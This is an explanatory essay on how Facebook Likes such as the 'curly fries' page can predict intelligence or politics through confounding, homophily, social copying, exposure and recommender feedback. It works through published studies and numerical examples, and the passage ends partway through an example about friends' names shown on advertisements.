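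Kording's explainer also gives a minimum error rate that more data cannot reduce. If a direct causal link would typically produce a correlation of σ, any rule based only on correlation strength will misclassify at least 31% of cases, assuming causal and background links are equally common.

The spread of background correlations for Curly Fries is probably narrower than 0.1, since a page that few people like can correlate only weakly with anything. A fair comparison would use other pages of similar popularity. If their fans' average scores also varied widely, Curly Fries would just be one of the pages that happened to rank near the top.

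### A page that stands in for education

In the 1920s, researchers found a small negative correlation between tooth decay and IQ, and some hygienists concluded that toxins from bad teeth lowered intelligence. According to Meehl, the accepted explanation today is that both depend on social class, so filling the children's teeth would not have raised their scores.

The same thing can happen with a Facebook page. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are graduates, and that graduates are more likely both to like the page and to score high. Suppose also that liking the page has no other connection to scoring high.

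| Group | Fans | High scorers among fans | Everyone else | High scorers among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 graduates | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| 500 non-graduates | 20 | 2 (10%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 42 (35%) | 880 | 208 (24%) |

In the whole sample, fans are more likely to be high scorers, and the link is statistically significant. The link disappears when we look at graduates and non-graduates separately. The page predicts scores only because 83% of its fans are graduates.

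*Adjustment* means comparing people within such groups and then averaging the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. If education is the only shared cause, this gives the share of high scorers we would see if an experimenter made everyone like the page:

P(high score | do(like)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

That is the same as the share in the whole sample, so the click has no effect. The share among people who chose to like the page is 35%, and a model without data on who has a degree can use the difference to improve its predictions.

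Age could work the same way. The Likes in the 2013 study predicted age far better than intelligence, so if scores varied with age among the test-takers, some pages would have predicted scores merely because liking them indicated a person's age. Whether a page still improves predictions once age and education are known is a separate, practical question.

### Race and political taste on Facebook

Ruch, Zhang and Macy (2022), in *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook*, tried this kind of adjustment on a large scale. They wanted to know why nonpolitical tastes, such as liking certain singers, divide liberals from conservatives. In spring 2017 they used Facebook's advertising tool to request the number of American users with each interest, broken down by political leaning and by race, education, age, gender or income. They collected about 138 million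 counts for 299,327 interests, of which 14,579 had political data.

They first gave each interest a score from −1, if all its partisan followers were liberal, to +1, if all were conservative:

alignment = 2 × (conservatives / (conservatives + liberals) − 0.5)

The most conservative interests were openly political, led by "Stop Illegal Immigration" at 0.991. The most liberal were Black performers, led by the rapper Dej Loaf at −0.979, which means that about 99% of Dej Loaf's partisan followers were liberal. But most Black Americans who take a political side are liberal, so the score could reflect who listens to the music and have little to do with politics.

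To adjust for race, the researchers measured how much more conservative an interest's followers in each racial group were than that group's users overall. They averaged these differences, weighting each group by its share of the followers. An interest scores zero if its Black followers are as conservative as Black users generally are, its White followers as conservative as White users, and so on. They repeated the procedure separately for education, age, gender and income.

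Adjusting for race removed Black performers from among the most liberal interests, which none of the other four adjustments did. After the race adjustment, the five most liberal interests were the Nissan Pivo (an electric concept car), the Democratic politician Adam Schiff, Planned Parenthood, and the satirists John Oliver and Andy Borowitz. The most conservative included the Texas governor Greg Abbott, Christian Zionism and a page called "Positively Republican!". When the researchers sorted the interests into 53 topics, every topic still leaned measurably liberal or conservative after adjustment.

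Ruch and colleagues describe the overall change as a 27.36% shift towards the political centre, but the figure comes from the adjustment for race alone. It is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after that adjustment, so at one point on the scale, the share of interests scoring below that point changed by 27.36 percentage points. It does not mean that the interests became 27% less partisan.

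Part of the shift also looks like a change of units. The formula for the original score doubles the distance from an even split, but the published formula for the adjusted score does not. An interest whose followers all came from evenly divided groups would need no adjustment, but its score would still fall by half. John Oliver's score fell by 50.3% and Adam Schiff's by 52.8%. If the researchers calculated the scores as their formulas describe, halving scores that follow a bell curve with the mean and spread they report would by itself produce a gap of about 19 points, more than the gaps they found for gender (18 points) and income (16 points).

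But a change of units can't reorder the interests, so the disappearance of Black performers from the liberal extreme is much better evidence of confounding than the 27.36%. The Nissan Pivo's place at the top is less convincing. Its score fell by only 8.1%, so on a common scale the adjustment moved it further from the centre.

Ruch and colleagues also checked their results against the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In 1993, conservatives liked rap music less than liberals did, with a regression coefficient of 0.086. Adding race to the model reduced the coefficient to 0.069, which was no longer statistically significant. They count this as support, but about 80% of the link remained, so race evidently explains part of it, and perhaps a modest part.

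Counts of this kind can't show whether the same people account for several of the patterns. The researchers could not compare liberal and conservative Black women of the same age and income, for example, because many of the 512 combinations would have contained almost no one. Facebook guessed users' political leanings, and in a Pew survey up to 27% of users disagreed with at least one of the labels it had given them. The researchers argue that race must be the cause because it comes before ideology. That order does rule out ideology as a cause of race, but it doesn't show which of the many differences between racial groups, such as neighbourhoods or radio stations, lead people to a singer or a party.

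### Why liberals drink lattes

With data on individuals, researchers can test one proposed shared cause against another. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, did this for a cliché of American politics. They used a 2014 national survey of about a thousand coffee drinkers, in which 16% of liberals, 11% of moderates and 9% of conservatives said they would order a latte in a coffee shop. So the cliché is true, although most people in every group preferred ordinary coffee.

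Mutz and Rao assumed that neither drinking lattes nor holding liberal views causes the other. They tested four possible reasons for the link by adding each to the model separately.

| Added to the model | Did it predict latte drinking? | Coefficient for liberal views |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 0.08 |
| number of Starbucks shops in the ZIP code | yes | 0.08 |
| household income | yes | 0.08 |
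| gender | yes | 0.08 |
| nationalism | yes | 0.01 |

Income, gender and the number of coffee shops all predicted who drinks lattes, but none of them changed the correlation between latte drinking and politics. A shared cause can explain a correlation only if it is related strongly enough to both sides, as nationalism was here. The survey measured nationalism by agreement with three statements, such as that American culture is superior to others. Mutz and Rao conclude that conservatives avoid lattes because the name sounds foreign, and connect this to a wider dispute over globalisation. In 2004 liberals were 7 percentage points more likely than conservatives to call globalisation mostly good, and by 2017 the gap had grown to 30 points.

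The explanation makes sense of a link that looked arbitrary, but some of it is conjecture. Nobody in the survey said why they avoided lattes, and the researchers did not test whether conservatives would order the same drink under an American name. The sample also fell from 1,059 people to 896 when they added nationalism to the analysis, and they did not report the original coefficient for those 896 alone. Copying among like-minded friends could also contribute to the link, as the sociologists DellaPosta, Shi and Macy proposed in 2015.

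There is also a question about the direction of the arrows. Nationalism might shape both people's politics and their coffee orders, which would make it a shared cause. Or people might adopt their party's views on foreign countries and then choose their coffee accordingly:

liberal views → less nationalism → latte

In that case, liberal views would indirectly cause latte drinking, and a preference for lattes would be a causal signal of liberal views. The coefficient would fall to 0.01 either way.

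### What adjustment can and cannot do

Adjustment removes the effect of a shared cause only if someone has measured that cause, and removes it completely only if the measurements are accurate. In the example with graduates, suppose the records put 20% of people in the wrong education group at random. Before adjustment, the share of high scorers is 11.4 percentage points higher among fans than among everyone else. Comparing people within the recorded groups reduces the gap to an average of 8.5 points. Education explains the entire gap, but adjusting for the faulty records removes only a quarter of it. A researcher who didn't know about the errors might conclude that something other than education links the page to intelligence.

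Meehl saw a related problem with social class, the factor psychologists most often adjust for. It partly stands in for unmeasured characteristics, so adjusting for it removes only some of their influence. According to *The Crud Factor*, adjusting for a few broad factors doesn't solve this, because background correlations are usually spread across many small patterns, most of which remain after the adjustment.

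Researchers can at least use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain a correlation. If fans are 1.5 times as likely as other people to be high scorers, a yes-or-no shared cause can explain the whole difference only if it is at least 1.5 times as common among fans. A degree could easily be that much more common among fans of a student joke page, but a rare medical condition probably could not. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, holds that for causal claims about groups that weren't randomised, this kind of analysis and the choice of what to adjust for matter more than which statistic researchers report.

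Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, because adjusting for the middle of an inverted fork can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose that 20% of people like a page about bar snacks and that, independently, 20% are high scorers. Both groups often go to pub quizzes. The chance of going is 10% for people in neither group, 50% for people in only one, and 90% for people in both. Among quiz-goers, 31% of the bar-snack fans are high scorers, compared with 56% of the others. Among people who stay at home, the figures are 5% and 12%. An analyst who adjusted for quiz attendance would conclude that liking bar snacks is a sign of low ability, although the two are unrelated in the full population.

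Rohrer warns against adjusting for such common effects, and also against adjusting for steps between a cause and its effect. If intelligence leads people to like the "Science" page only by making them more interested in science, the link would vanish among people who are equally interested, as it did among graduates. A real causal signal would then look like a spurious correlation.

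## How friendship and copying link an unrelated page to a trait

The shared causes described so far act on each person separately, but a correlation can also arise through friendship. A page that spreads from friend to friend can end up with fans who resemble one another, even if nothing about the page appeals to people of that kind. Golbeck explained the curly-fries link this way in her 2013 talk.

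### A clever fan with clever friends

Golbeck's explanation has five steps:

1. A clever person starts the page, or one of the first people to like it would score high on the test.
2. That person's friends see the Like. People tend to be friends with others like themselves, which sociologists call *homophily*, so many of these friends are clever too.
3. Some of the friends like the page as well. Taking up a behaviour because a contact shows it is *copying*, or social contagion.
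4. The page reaches the friends of those friends, who are also cleverer than average, and keeps spreading in the same way.
5. In the end a large share of the fans are clever, so a Like indicates intelligence although the content has nothing to do with it.

She introduced this with the words "if I were to give you a hypothesis" and offered no data about the page itself. Nobody appears to have published a record of how the page spread, so we don't know who its first fans were or how they would have scored. Abel, in *Liking curly fries could indicate high intelligence, study finds*, reported that the page had nearly one million fans soon after the study came out. The number had risen steeply since the study's release, so the page had fewer fans when the researchers collected their data, but Abel doesn't say how many fewer.

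### How quickly the founder's trace fades

A simple calculation shows why the way a page grows matters. Suppose that half the population is clever, that everyone has the same number of friends, and that 80% of friendships join people of the same type. Suppose also that both types are equally willing to like the page once a friend has. If s is the share of the founder's type among the people reached at one step, the share at the next step is

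0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

The first term counts friends of people who share the founder's type, and the second counts people of the founder's type who are friends with someone of the other type. Whatever the share's distance from one half, the next step reduces it to 60% of what it was. The founder's own type is certain, so after g steps the share is

1/2 + 1/2 × (0.6)^g

This gives 80% among the founder's friends, 68% among friends of those friends, 61% at the third step and 54% at the fifth. If only 65% of friendships joined people of the same type, the share would be 51% by the third step.

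A page's fans come from every step of the cascade, but if the cascade is growing, most come from the last step. If each fan brings in ten more, the page has 111 fans after two steps, and 69% of them share the founder's type. After six steps it has 1.1 million fans, and 52.5% share the founder's type. If "clever" means the top half of a bell curve, the fans would average 0.31 standard deviations above the population mean after two steps, but only 0.04 after six. A difference that small would be unlikely to put a page among the best predictors of intelligence.

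A page's size matters only because large pages usually take more steps to grow. If each fan brought in 100 others, the page would pass a million fans in three steps, and 61% of them would be of the founder's type. Golbeck's explanation therefore fits a small page, or one that spread in very few steps, better than a page that became popular through long chains of friends.

The assumption that 80% of friendships join people of the same type implies a correlation of 0.6 between friends, which is probably too high for intelligence. People may resemble their friends in intelligence mostly because they resemble them in other ways. *Who Follows Whom* (Quintana Mathe, 2026) examined 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records. Living near each other was the strongest predictor of whether one person followed another. Similarity in age and race was also quite important, while party mattered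 relatively little. If Facebook friendships are similar, the later fans of a page that spreads through friends should resemble its early fans more in region and age than in intelligence.

### How Facebook pages actually spread

*Gesundheit! Modeling Contagion through Facebook News Feed*, by Sun, Rosenn and colleagues, is the closest thing to a record of how the Curly Fries page spread, though it followed other pages. The study used Facebook's logs to track 262,985 pages created between February and August 2008. The News Feed, which listed friends' recent activity on each user's homepage, showed when someone became a fan of a page. If Bob saw that Alice had become a fan and then became one himself within 24 hours, the researchers drew a link from Alice to Bob.

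Some of the resulting chains had as many as 82 levels. Large pages grew from many founders. Facebook's *A new look at the path to popularity* (2009), a summary for general readers, states, "No single person is accountable for the popularity of a Page". On pages with more than 1,000 fans, an average of 14.8% of the fans in the largest connected group had arrived on their own, perhaps through a search or an advertisement. Their separate chains merged whenever someone joined after seeing two friends from different chains do so.

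One of the ten pages that the researchers examined more closely was for Fuddruckers, a restaurant chain, which makes it the page most similar to Curly Fries in the data. It had 10,269 fans. About 44% of them belonged to the largest connected group, 36% had no link to any other fan, and the longest chain of fans had 27 steps. Across the ten pages, two-thirds of the people who arrived on their own had no followers. For those who did, the longest chain they started was usually no more than three steps.

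Short chains help Golbeck's explanation, because the starter's type is still visible after two or three steps. The number of starters is a bigger problem than the length of the chains. Suppose 1,000 fans trace back to 150 people who found the page independently, each as likely to be clever as not. The share of clever people among those 150 would typically be within about four percentage points of one half, and copying would shrink that difference further. With thousands of starters, hardly any difference would remain.

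A larger difference could remain if most of the starters were clever, perhaps because the page's humour appealed to clever people or because it first spread at a few universities. But then something other than copying would have created the link. If 70% of the starters were clever, the simple model above would give 62% among the friends who copied them, so copying would have weakened the link as the page grew.

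The logs are limited evidence of copying. Bob may have seen Alice's announcement and become a fan for his own reasons, and the data come from an early version of Facebook. Facebook also decided how many friends' feeds displayed the announcement, which heavily affected how far a chain went.

### When friends keep copying one another

In Golbeck's explanation, each person copies once. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed with a simulation that the outcome is different when friends keep copying one another.

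Each person in the model has a fixed trait with two possible values, and people with the same trait are more likely to be friends. A fair coin flip decides each person's starting choice, red or black, so the trait has no bearing on it. At every step, the computer picks a person at random and then one of that person's friends, and the first person copies the friend's choice. Very rarely, the first person takes the opposite choice instead, which keeps the population from getting stuck in agreement.

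After 3,000 steps, one colour was visibly more common among people with one trait. Shalizi and Thomas regressed choice on trait at several points during the run, much as a survey researcher would. The association became statistically significant in one direction, and later it reversed and became significant in the other. They repeated the simulation on a network with the same average number of friends but no homophily, and there the deviations from zero were much smaller. (Ordinary significance tests treat the people as independent, which overstates the evidence in both networks.)

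The association appears because copying makes neighbours agree, and neighbours mostly share a trait. A person's trait therefore helps predict which part of the network they are in, and so which colour they chose. The trait first went with red and then with black, though the people and their traits stayed the same, so a natural affinity between a trait and a colour could not explain the change. A researcher who surveyed this population once would have seen only one of these associations and might have found a plausible explanation for it.

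The strength of such an association depends more on the number of separate circles of friends than on the number of people. Suppose a population consists of 100 closed circles, half with only clever members and half with no clever members, and copying has led each circle to settle on red or black at random. The correlation between cleverness and colour will typically be about 0.1, positive or negative, whether each circle has ten members or ten thousand. If a million people chose independently, it would be about 0.001. This is an extreme case, because real circles overlap and their members don't all agree, but it shows how copying can leave a noticeable correlation in a very large population.

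Shalizi's online notes, *Assortative Social Networks and Neutral Cultural Evolution* (2025), add that if people only ever copy, everyone eventually makes the same choice and the association disappears, though this may take a very long time. The notes also say that trait and choice should be nearly independent among people in the same tightly connected community. The community screens off the trait from the choice, as bad food screened off one actor's illness from the other's. For Curly Fries, one could test this by comparing fans with non-fans in the same circle of friends. If copying produced the link, the difference in scores should mostly vanish. It could also vanish if the friends shared a college and the college was the real cause, so the comparison could refute Golbeck's explanation more easily than confirm it.

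The model describes a single Like poorly. In the simulation, everyone always holds one of two options and switches back and forth. But most Facebook users never saw the Curly Fries page, and people who liked it had little reason to withdraw the Like. Repeated copying is more plausible for habits, such as liking joke pages about food. If one circle of clever friends picked up that habit and another didn't, several such pages could correlate with intelligence at once.

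### Telling friendship from copying

Shalizi and Thomas also explain why it is so hard to tell from records of behaviour whether one person copied another. They begin with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Joey and his friend Ian both jump. Ian might have been inspired by Joey's example. But they might also have met because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, and a love of thrills explains both the roller coasters and the jumping. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that both have good reason to jump.

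The love of thrills causes the most trouble, because usually nobody has measured it. With Likes in place of jumps, the diagram looks like this:

Joey's earlier Like ← Joey's taste → friendship ← Ian's taste → Ian's later Like

Two people's tastes both affect whether they become friends, so friendship is in the middle of an inverted fork. Examining pairs of friends means selecting cases by friendship, which makes the friends' tastes correlate. Joey's earlier Like then predicts Ian's later one even if Ian never noticed Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when such a taste is unmeasured, observational data can't separate its effect from that of copying without strong assumptions.

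Any two of homophily, copying, and a direct effect of people's traits on their behaviour can together look like the third. In the simulation with red and black, homophily and copying produced what looked like an effect of the trait. A table of Likes and test scores, like the one in the 2013 study, therefore can't show whether clever people enjoy the page or merely have friends who liked it.

One-sided friendships can suggest influence where there is none. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, Joey seems to be influencing Ian, and some researchers had hoped to detect influence this way. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who did not influence one another but had an unmeasured trait that affected both friendship and behaviour. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the difference between the two directions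 still had the sign that influence would produce, compared with the 50% expected if the method worked.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to separate influence from homophily in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*. They studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger during the first months of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. At the end of the period, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among a non-adopter's. Friends also tended to adopt within two days of each other, which looks like strong evidence of copying.

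The researchers then compared people who had a friend using the service with people who had no such friend but were equally likely to have one, judging by 46 recorded characteristics. These included age, location, phone type and the kinds of web pages people read. In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen people, but only about three times as likely as their matched counterparts. Homophily explained just over half of the adoptions that followed a friend's. It also explained part of the close timing, since people with similar tastes often want a new gadget at the same time.

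They found that the earliest adopters resembled their adopting friends more closely than later adopters resembled theirs, which supports the first part of Golbeck's explanation. If pages spread in the same way, early fans would be unusually alike, and the page would be a better indicator of a trait at that stage than it later became.

Shalizi and Thomas object that matching can deal only with characteristics related to those Yahoo recorded. If enthusiasm for new technology affected both friendships and adoption but wasn't reflected in the records, its effect would still be counted as influence. Aral and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate for influence, 49.8% of the adoptions, an upper bound. The study is therefore good evidence that simple comparisons greatly exaggerate copying, but it doesn't show that copying explains all of that 49.8%.

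An experiment can measure how much the objection matters in practice. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used one in which Facebook randomly withheld some announcements that a friend had shared a web link. Comparing people who saw an announcement with people who would have seen it if Facebook had not withheld it gives the real effect of the friend's behaviour. Eckles and Bakshy then tried to recover that effect from non-randomised data.

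| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for users' characteristics | overstated the effect by 320% |
| Adjustment for demographics and other common variables | removed little of the bias |
| Adjustment for closely related past behaviour | removed 91% of the bias |
| Adjustment for more than 3,700 past behaviours | removed over 97% of the bias |

The objection is correct in principle, but good records of past behaviour can make the remaining error small. For the Curly Fries page, the most useful records would be what users had liked before they saw it, especially similar pages. Eckles and Bakshy caution that their results are less encouraging for rare or new behaviours, which have no closely related history. And their experiment was about sharing news and other links, which may spread differently from Likes for a page.

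The evidence that people copy Likes is weaker. Stöckli and Hofer (2020), in *Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook*, found that people who are keen to meet others' expectations said they followed other users' behaviour more often. The same tendency predicted how readily people said they would like various topics. But the Likes were hypothetical, the behaviour was self-reported, and the researchers did not vary what participants' friends had done.

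### How small differences grow

In the calculation above, one friend's Like was enough, and copying could only dilute the difference between the two types. The result changes if people wait until two friends have liked the page. While fans are still rare, the chance of having two fans among one's friends is roughly proportional to the square of the chance of having one, so the share of clever people at the next step becomes

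(0.2 + 0.6s)² / [(0.2 + 0.6s)² + (0.8 − 0.6s)²]

If the first fans are all clever, the share is 94% at the first step and still 88% at the fifth, compared with 54% before. It never falls below 87%. Even a tiny initial difference grows, because squaring increases the lead of whichever type is ahead. If 51% of the first fans are clever, the share rises to 56% after ten steps and continues towards 87%. The difference grows only if more than 75% of friendships join people of the same type. Below that, mixing between the types makes it fade, as before.

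Researchers call it *complex diffusion* when people need to see several contacts do something before they join in. Liking a page about curly fries takes almost no effort, so one friend's example may be enough. But *The diffusion of support in an online social movement* found evidence of complex diffusion in another easy action on Facebook, changing one's profile picture to an equal sign in support of same-sex marriage. That was a public statement on a disputed question, so people may have wanted to see more friends do it first than they would before liking a page about curly fries.

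In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) proposed that this general kind of growth explains why so many tastes correlate with politics. They examined 22,572 pairwise correlations from the General Social Survey for 1972 to 2010. Liberals were more likely to read horoscopes and enjoy reggae, and conservatives were more likely to feel that a child could produce modern art. Demographic differences explained only part of the pattern. In a summary for general readers, they add that anyone can invent a story for a single correlation, but inventing one for each of the 14,436 statistically significant correlations would exhaust the imagination.

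Their alternative was a computer model in which simulated people interact mostly with others who resemble them and adopt some of their opinions. People who agree become more likely to interact, which makes them agree more. As a result, opinions with no inherent connection became widely aligned. When the researchers let a person's demographic background influence opinions directly, even a tiny effect grew into a large division. In the same way, a page that appealed very slightly more to clever people could end up with a markedly clever following.

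Macy's *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization* describes a related model in which simulated people have ten randomly assigned traits and also move away from those who differ from them. In runs that end in full polarisation, all 45 pairs of traits become highly correlated, but which values go together is arbitrary, so lattes might go with liberals in one run and conservatives in the next.

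These models show that the process could create such correlations, not that it did. Mutz and Rao point out that DellaPosta and colleagues never tested whether liberals really drink more lattes. In their own survey, described earlier, Mutz and Rao confirmed the link and traced it to nationalism. DellaPosta and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that liberals simply prefer foreign things, but doubted it because it would not explain why liberals like home-grown New Age spirituality. Both groups could be right, each about different tastes. Copying might also have helped connect nationalism with conservative politics in the first place, but a survey taken at a single time can't show whether it did.

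### The same issues in parallel worlds

If chance and copying decide which taste goes with which group, rerunning history should give different results. Macy, Deri and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans (*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, 2019).

In the first experiment, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers. The researchers chose topics on which people had few fixed opinions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of ten "worlds". In eight, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement in their own world, and their answers updated what the next person saw. In the other two, participants answered without this information.

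In the worlds with influence, the two parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among the rest. In the independent worlds the gaps were 10 and 8 points. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that favoured a statement in one world opposed it in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse was true.

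When the researchers compared the influence worlds two at a time, the party more likely to agree differed in 49% of cases, about as often as with a coin flip. This figure must use a different standard from the count of 13 issues, because it could not exceed 37% if the other seven issues had never changed sides. The count of 13 probably leaves out reversals too small to be clear.

The opinions of the first ten people to answer predicted the later difference between the parties with a correlation of 0.67. The difference in the independent worlds, which reflects each statement's own appeal to the two parties, predicted it with a correlation of only 0.18. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.43 for what seems to be the same comparison, but the first ten people's opinions were the better predictor by either figure.

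The second experiment reversed this result. Its 2,310 participants played a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree with each statement. They chose a reason why the parties might differ and made their prediction before giving their own opinion. The outcome correlated more strongly with a statement's own appeal (0.69) than with the first ten answers (0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew attention to the content and away from what earlier participants had said. So early movers matter most when people respond quickly and have little interest in the content, as they probably do when they like a page about curly fries.

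Participants in the experiment saw each party's position in red or blue and were asked to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", whereas nobody on Facebook saw a label showing that high scorers liked a page. Friendship would have had to lead people to copy their own type instead, and it does so less reliably than a label, because even in the generous example above one friend in five is of the other type. In this respect, the experiment probably exaggerates how easily copying could link a page to intelligence.

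The researchers also deliberately designed the labels to show which party was ahead but not by how much, so a small lead looked the same as a large one. In an earlier experiment on music downloads, participants saw how popular each song was in their own world, and a later reanalysis found that the worlds with influence were gradually converging on those without it. Facebook users see individual friends and sometimes the total number of fans, so an accidental early lead might correct itself there too. But the participants were strangers who never spoke to each other, and Macy and colleagues expect that direct contact would have made influence much stronger.

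Even if copying produced the curly-fries link, the page could still be a usable proxy. Macy and colleagues note that a correlation created by a cascade should appear again in a second sample from the same population, but not necessarily in another population, even an otherwise identical one. Researchers could test for copying by looking for the link among Facebook users in a country where a similar page spread separately. An absent or reversed link would fit an accident of copying, while the same link in several countries would suggest that something about the page, or the people it appeals to, helps produce it.

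This check would no longer work on the original page's current fans, because news coverage of the 2013 study told readers that clever people liked the page, which gave it something very like a party label. Abel reported that some users seemed to be liking it to look more intelligent, and those fans were influenced by the news rather than by their friends.

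## What people are shown and who is recorded

A person can copy a friend's Like only after seeing it, and Facebook decided who saw it. A Like enters a researcher's data only if the person sees the page, clicks Like and belongs to the sample. If clever people were more likely to see the Curly Fries page, or if its cleverer fans were more willing to take the test, liking the page could predict intelligence even if clever people enjoyed it no more than anyone else.

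### Equal taste, unequal exposure

*Exposure* is whether a person was shown an item and so had the chance to respond to it. For anyone in the data,

P(Like) = P(shown) × P(Like given shown)

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people are high scorers, and they are twice as likely as the others to see a page. In both groups, 10% of the people who see the page like it.

| Group | People | Saw the page | Liked it | Share of the group who liked it |
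|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 80 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 160 | 2% |

A third of the people who liked the page are high scorers, compared with a fifth of the population, so a Like predicts a high score. But among the 2,400 people who saw the page, the share of high scorers is a third both for those who liked it and for those who didn't, so once we know who saw the page, a Like doesn't help predict their scores.

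The 2013 data could not show this, because a zero in the matrix of users and Likes could mean either that the user had seen the page and ignored it or that they had never seen it. In the example, 78% of the zeros belong to people who never saw the page.

### Who sees what

An item's position in a feed affects how many people respond to it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked which posts they would like to read. Each person saw three sets of ten posts, and the researchers rotated the order within each set so that the same post appeared in different positions for different people. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice, and they rated a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality about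 the same wherever it appeared. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports a strong effect of position on Likes in a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky. But a personalised feed may put the posts a reader would like most at the top, so the rotated screenshots are better evidence that position itself has an effect.

Recommenders also choose items according to what a person and similar people did before. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled this for Italian Twitter users who retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. Their model first estimates which accounts' posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them. In the fitted model, exposure depended mostly on a user's own history and on the most similar users. An account's visibility also grew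 with how often it posted, but less than proportionally. In 54 of 55 comparisons, the model fitted a month's retweets better than a copy of the previous month's retweets did. But the researchers had no record of what Twitter displayed and inferred exposure from earlier retweets, so the split between exposure and response depends on the model's assumptions.

Advertising can make what people see depend directly on their friends. Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues (2012) explain in *Social Influence in Social Advertising* that Facebook could aim an advertisement for a page at people whose friends already liked the page. If the first fans of Curly Fries were clever, such an advertisement would have reached a cleverer audience than average.

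*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the algorithm off. A model that later used those follows to predict users' politics would be relying on what the feed had shown them as well as on their own choices.

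### When a model learns from its own recommendations

Suppose a platform shows a page to 500 people in each of two groups, and both groups enjoy it equally. By chance, 55 people in the first group click Like and 45 in the second. The recommender predicts from these counts that the page suits the first group better, and gives that group all 1,000 showings the next week, which bring in another 100 Likes. The totals are now 155 and 45. The second group no longer sees the page, so it produces no data that could correct the mistake.

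In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of feedback in communities of 100 users. At each step, every user picked one item, weighing personal preference against the item's rank. An item in tenth place counted for 16% as much as it would have in first place. When they retrained the recommenders at every step, users' choices became more alike than their preferences justified, without making the users better off. When they trained the recommenders only once, the effect was small and soon faded.

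A held-out test can fail to reveal this problem, because the earlier recommender also shaped the held-out data. Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favours new recommenders that resemble the old one. In the example with two groups, a model that predicts Likes only from the first group would look very accurate.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) measured feedback on a large Chinese short-video app. In a 2022 campaign, 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking of these videos for a random tenth of its users until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Those in the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the app at night that week, and 3.6% more eight weeks later.

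Over those eight weeks, the app also served them 6.8% more videos about games than it served the other users, and they watched 8.8% more. The number watched is the number served times the share watched, so roughly three-quarters of the increase came from what the app served. Someone who saw only the viewing records might conclude that this group liked games more, although the two groups were alike before the campaign.

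Luo and colleagues think that responses to the celebrity videos revealed interests that the recommender had underestimated. The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign changed later feeds, but their explanation for the change is less certain. After the campaign, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and only 0.6% for celebrity videos, which is odd if the system had mainly detected an interest in celebrities.

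Recommendations don't make viewing records worthless as evidence of taste. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to two million Netflix users. They compared a person to whom Netflix recommended a title with an average person who did not get the recommendation, and split the difference in their chances of watching it into three parts:

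| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The person was already more likely to watch the title | 51.3% |
| A recommendation makes anyone more likely to watch | 6.8% |
| The recommendation has an extra effect on the people Netflix picks | 41.9% |

About half the difference would therefore exist without the recommendation. The estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything about users and titles that affected both recommendations and viewing. They checked the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles against a randomised experiment, and the two correlated at 0.86. Other analyses may not meet the assumption so well. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary engineering practices, such as building a recommender from separate modules, often lead a model to ignore information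 that affected earlier recommendations.

### A friend's name on an advertisement

Bakshy and colleagues ran two experiments on Facebook in 2011 that separate the effect of seeing a friend's Like from what the Like predicts. In the first, each advertisement showed a page and the names of up to three friends who liked it. The researchers randomly chose how many of the available names to display for each of 101.6 million user-advertisement pairs.

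Invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose the advertisement gets the following number of Likes per 10,000 pairs:

| Friends who like the page | One name displayed | Two names displayed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | – |
| Two | 15 | 16.5 |

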